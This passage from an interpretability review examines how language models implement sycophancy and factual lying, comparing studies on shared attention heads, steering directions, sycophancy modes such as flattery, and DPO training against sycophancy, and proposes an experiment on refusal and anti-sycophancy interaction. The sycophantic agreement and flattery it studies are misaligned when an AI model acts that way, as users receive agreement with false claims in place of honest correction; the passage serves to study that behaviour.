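Pandey also tested agreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Across five models, the most important heads for opinions overlapped with those for sycophancy and factual lying more than chance would predict, though only four heads appeared on all three lists in Gemma-2-2B. The opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one (absolute cosines below 0.14). For sycophancy and factual lying, the cosine between each important head's outputs in the two tasks averaged 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model.

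Zeroing the common heads changed opinion agreement only slightly, and the direction of the change differed between models. The heads were therefore active in the opinion task, but the experiments do not establish what they contributed.

### Necessity tests at 70 billion parameters

In larger models, the shared heads passed tests of sufficiency but failed tests of necessity. The table shows the effect of copying in the heads' clean activations, and of replacing their outputs with averages:

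| Model | Restored by clean activations | Lost by averaging | Lost by averaging random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey attributes the failures to redundancy, but even full self-repair would only bring the loss close to zero. A loss of −20.1% means the intervention moved the margin in the opposite direction, which needs further explanation. Removing the shared heads together with their suspected backups, as Gong and colleagues did for name completion, would test whether redundancy is the cause.

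The word "sufficient" also overstates the role of heads that restore 13% of a gap. Pandey cites a much larger figure for Llama-3.3-70B, in which connections from shared heads restored 1,732 times as much as other connections on the factual task. Such ratios become very large when the other connections restore almost nothing, so they do not show that the shared heads account for most of the behaviour.

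Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream had clearer effects, raising sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. This is good evidence that the direction matters in large models, but many components besides the shared heads could contribute to it.

### What remained after further training

Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. Its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model, but the two tasks still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, down from 57. Pandey concludes that the new training masked the circuit without removing it, and cites the larger effect of removing the sycophancy direction as further evidence.

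But after that removal, the newer model was still less sycophantic than the older one, at about 30% compared with 50%, so the new training must have changed something besides the use of that direction. The survival of the shared heads is also unsurprising. A model needs to recognise a false claim to correct it, so there is no reason for training against sycophancy to erase a falsehood signal. The signal's survival does not mean that the model also kept a hidden tendency to agree.

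### Directions against heads

Pandey's finding of shared heads is compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding of separate directions, because a head can write along different directions for different behaviours, as Pandey's opinion experiment suggests. The two studies also compared different behaviours, since Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test lying and Pandey did not test praise.

The two studies may even have measured the same signal. Pandey's sycophancy task compares users who are wrong with users who are right, and sycophantic agreement differs from genuine agreement in the same way. A signal that marks false claims could therefore separate Vennemeyer and colleagues' two agreement directions and also put the same heads on both of Pandey's lists. Ranking heads for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in one model would test this directly.

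*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) measured directions and heads together in Gemma-2-9B. It used system prompts to induce three proposed modes of sycophancy (warm accommodation, flattery and conflict avoidance) across 948 situations. From layer 14 onwards, a probe identified the mode with 100% accuracy, while a language model that read only the answers reached 57.8%.

Each mode had its own system prompt, so the probe could have relied on traces of the prompt's wording. Probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18 in situations designed to induce a mode without such a prompt. But they transferred imperfectly between the two settings, reaching 81.7% at layer 22 after correcting for a constant difference between the settings. The modes therefore look partly the same with and without the system prompts.

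The heads were much less distinct. Of 96 tested, 26 mattered more for warm accommodation than for the other modes, and none was specific to flattery or conflict avoidance. Yet flattery had the most compact set of directions, so how localised a behaviour is in directions can be a poor guide to how localised it is in heads.

Adding a mode's eight main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift for flattery, 86% for warm accommodation and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing such directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues interpret the small effect of removal as redundancy, but they removed the directions only at the last token of a single layer, so later layers could have recovered the information from other tokens.

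### Two alignment trainings in one model

None of these studies directly tested how two behaviours interact, which would require training the same model on each behaviour separately and on both together. None compared refusal with sycophancy in the same model. The evidence so far is about mechanisms that coexist after training, and it reveals little about how learning one behaviour changes another.

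Pandey's experiment comes closest. It used DPO to train two chat models on 1,000 preference pairs that rewarded correcting mistaken users and agreeing with correct ones. To control for the general effects of training, a sham version used the same prompts but randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

After training, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on the sycophancy task still detected false statements in the other task about as well as before. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.026, compared with at most 0.002 after sham training. These results suggest that the models learned to correct users without losing the signal that the probe used to detect falsehoods, although the small adapters left most weights unchanged.

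Sycophancy and factual judgement showed some sign of interacting. Before the training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral-7B slightly increased the gap between its responses to true and false statements, but after the training it reduced the gap by 18%. Removing the factual direction reduced sycophancy by 14% before training and 22% after. The training may therefore have strengthened the interaction, but Pandey trained for only one of the two behaviours and did not test refusal.

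Chen and colleagues found that safety and helpfulness neurons overlap. This suggests another possible interaction, but it does not show what would happen if one model received both kinds of training.

A direct test of whether refusal training and anti-sycophancy training interfere needs four versions of the same starting model, given refusal training, anti-sycophancy training, both, or only sham training. Suppose the models refuse 90%, 25%, 70% and 20% of harmful requests, respectively. Compared with sham training, refusal training adds 70 percentage points and anti-sycophancy training adds 5, but the two together add only 50. The interaction is therefore −25 points, because the combined gain is 25 points below the sum of the separate gains. The same calculation for sycophancy would show whether the combined training also reduced sycophancy by less than the separate results predict.

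Researchers should give every version the same total amount of training, using sham examples to make up any difference, and should train the combined version in both orders in case the second training overwrites the first. They could then patch the two mechanisms in all four models to see whether a change in behaviour comes from shared heads, shared directions or later layers that both behaviours depend on.
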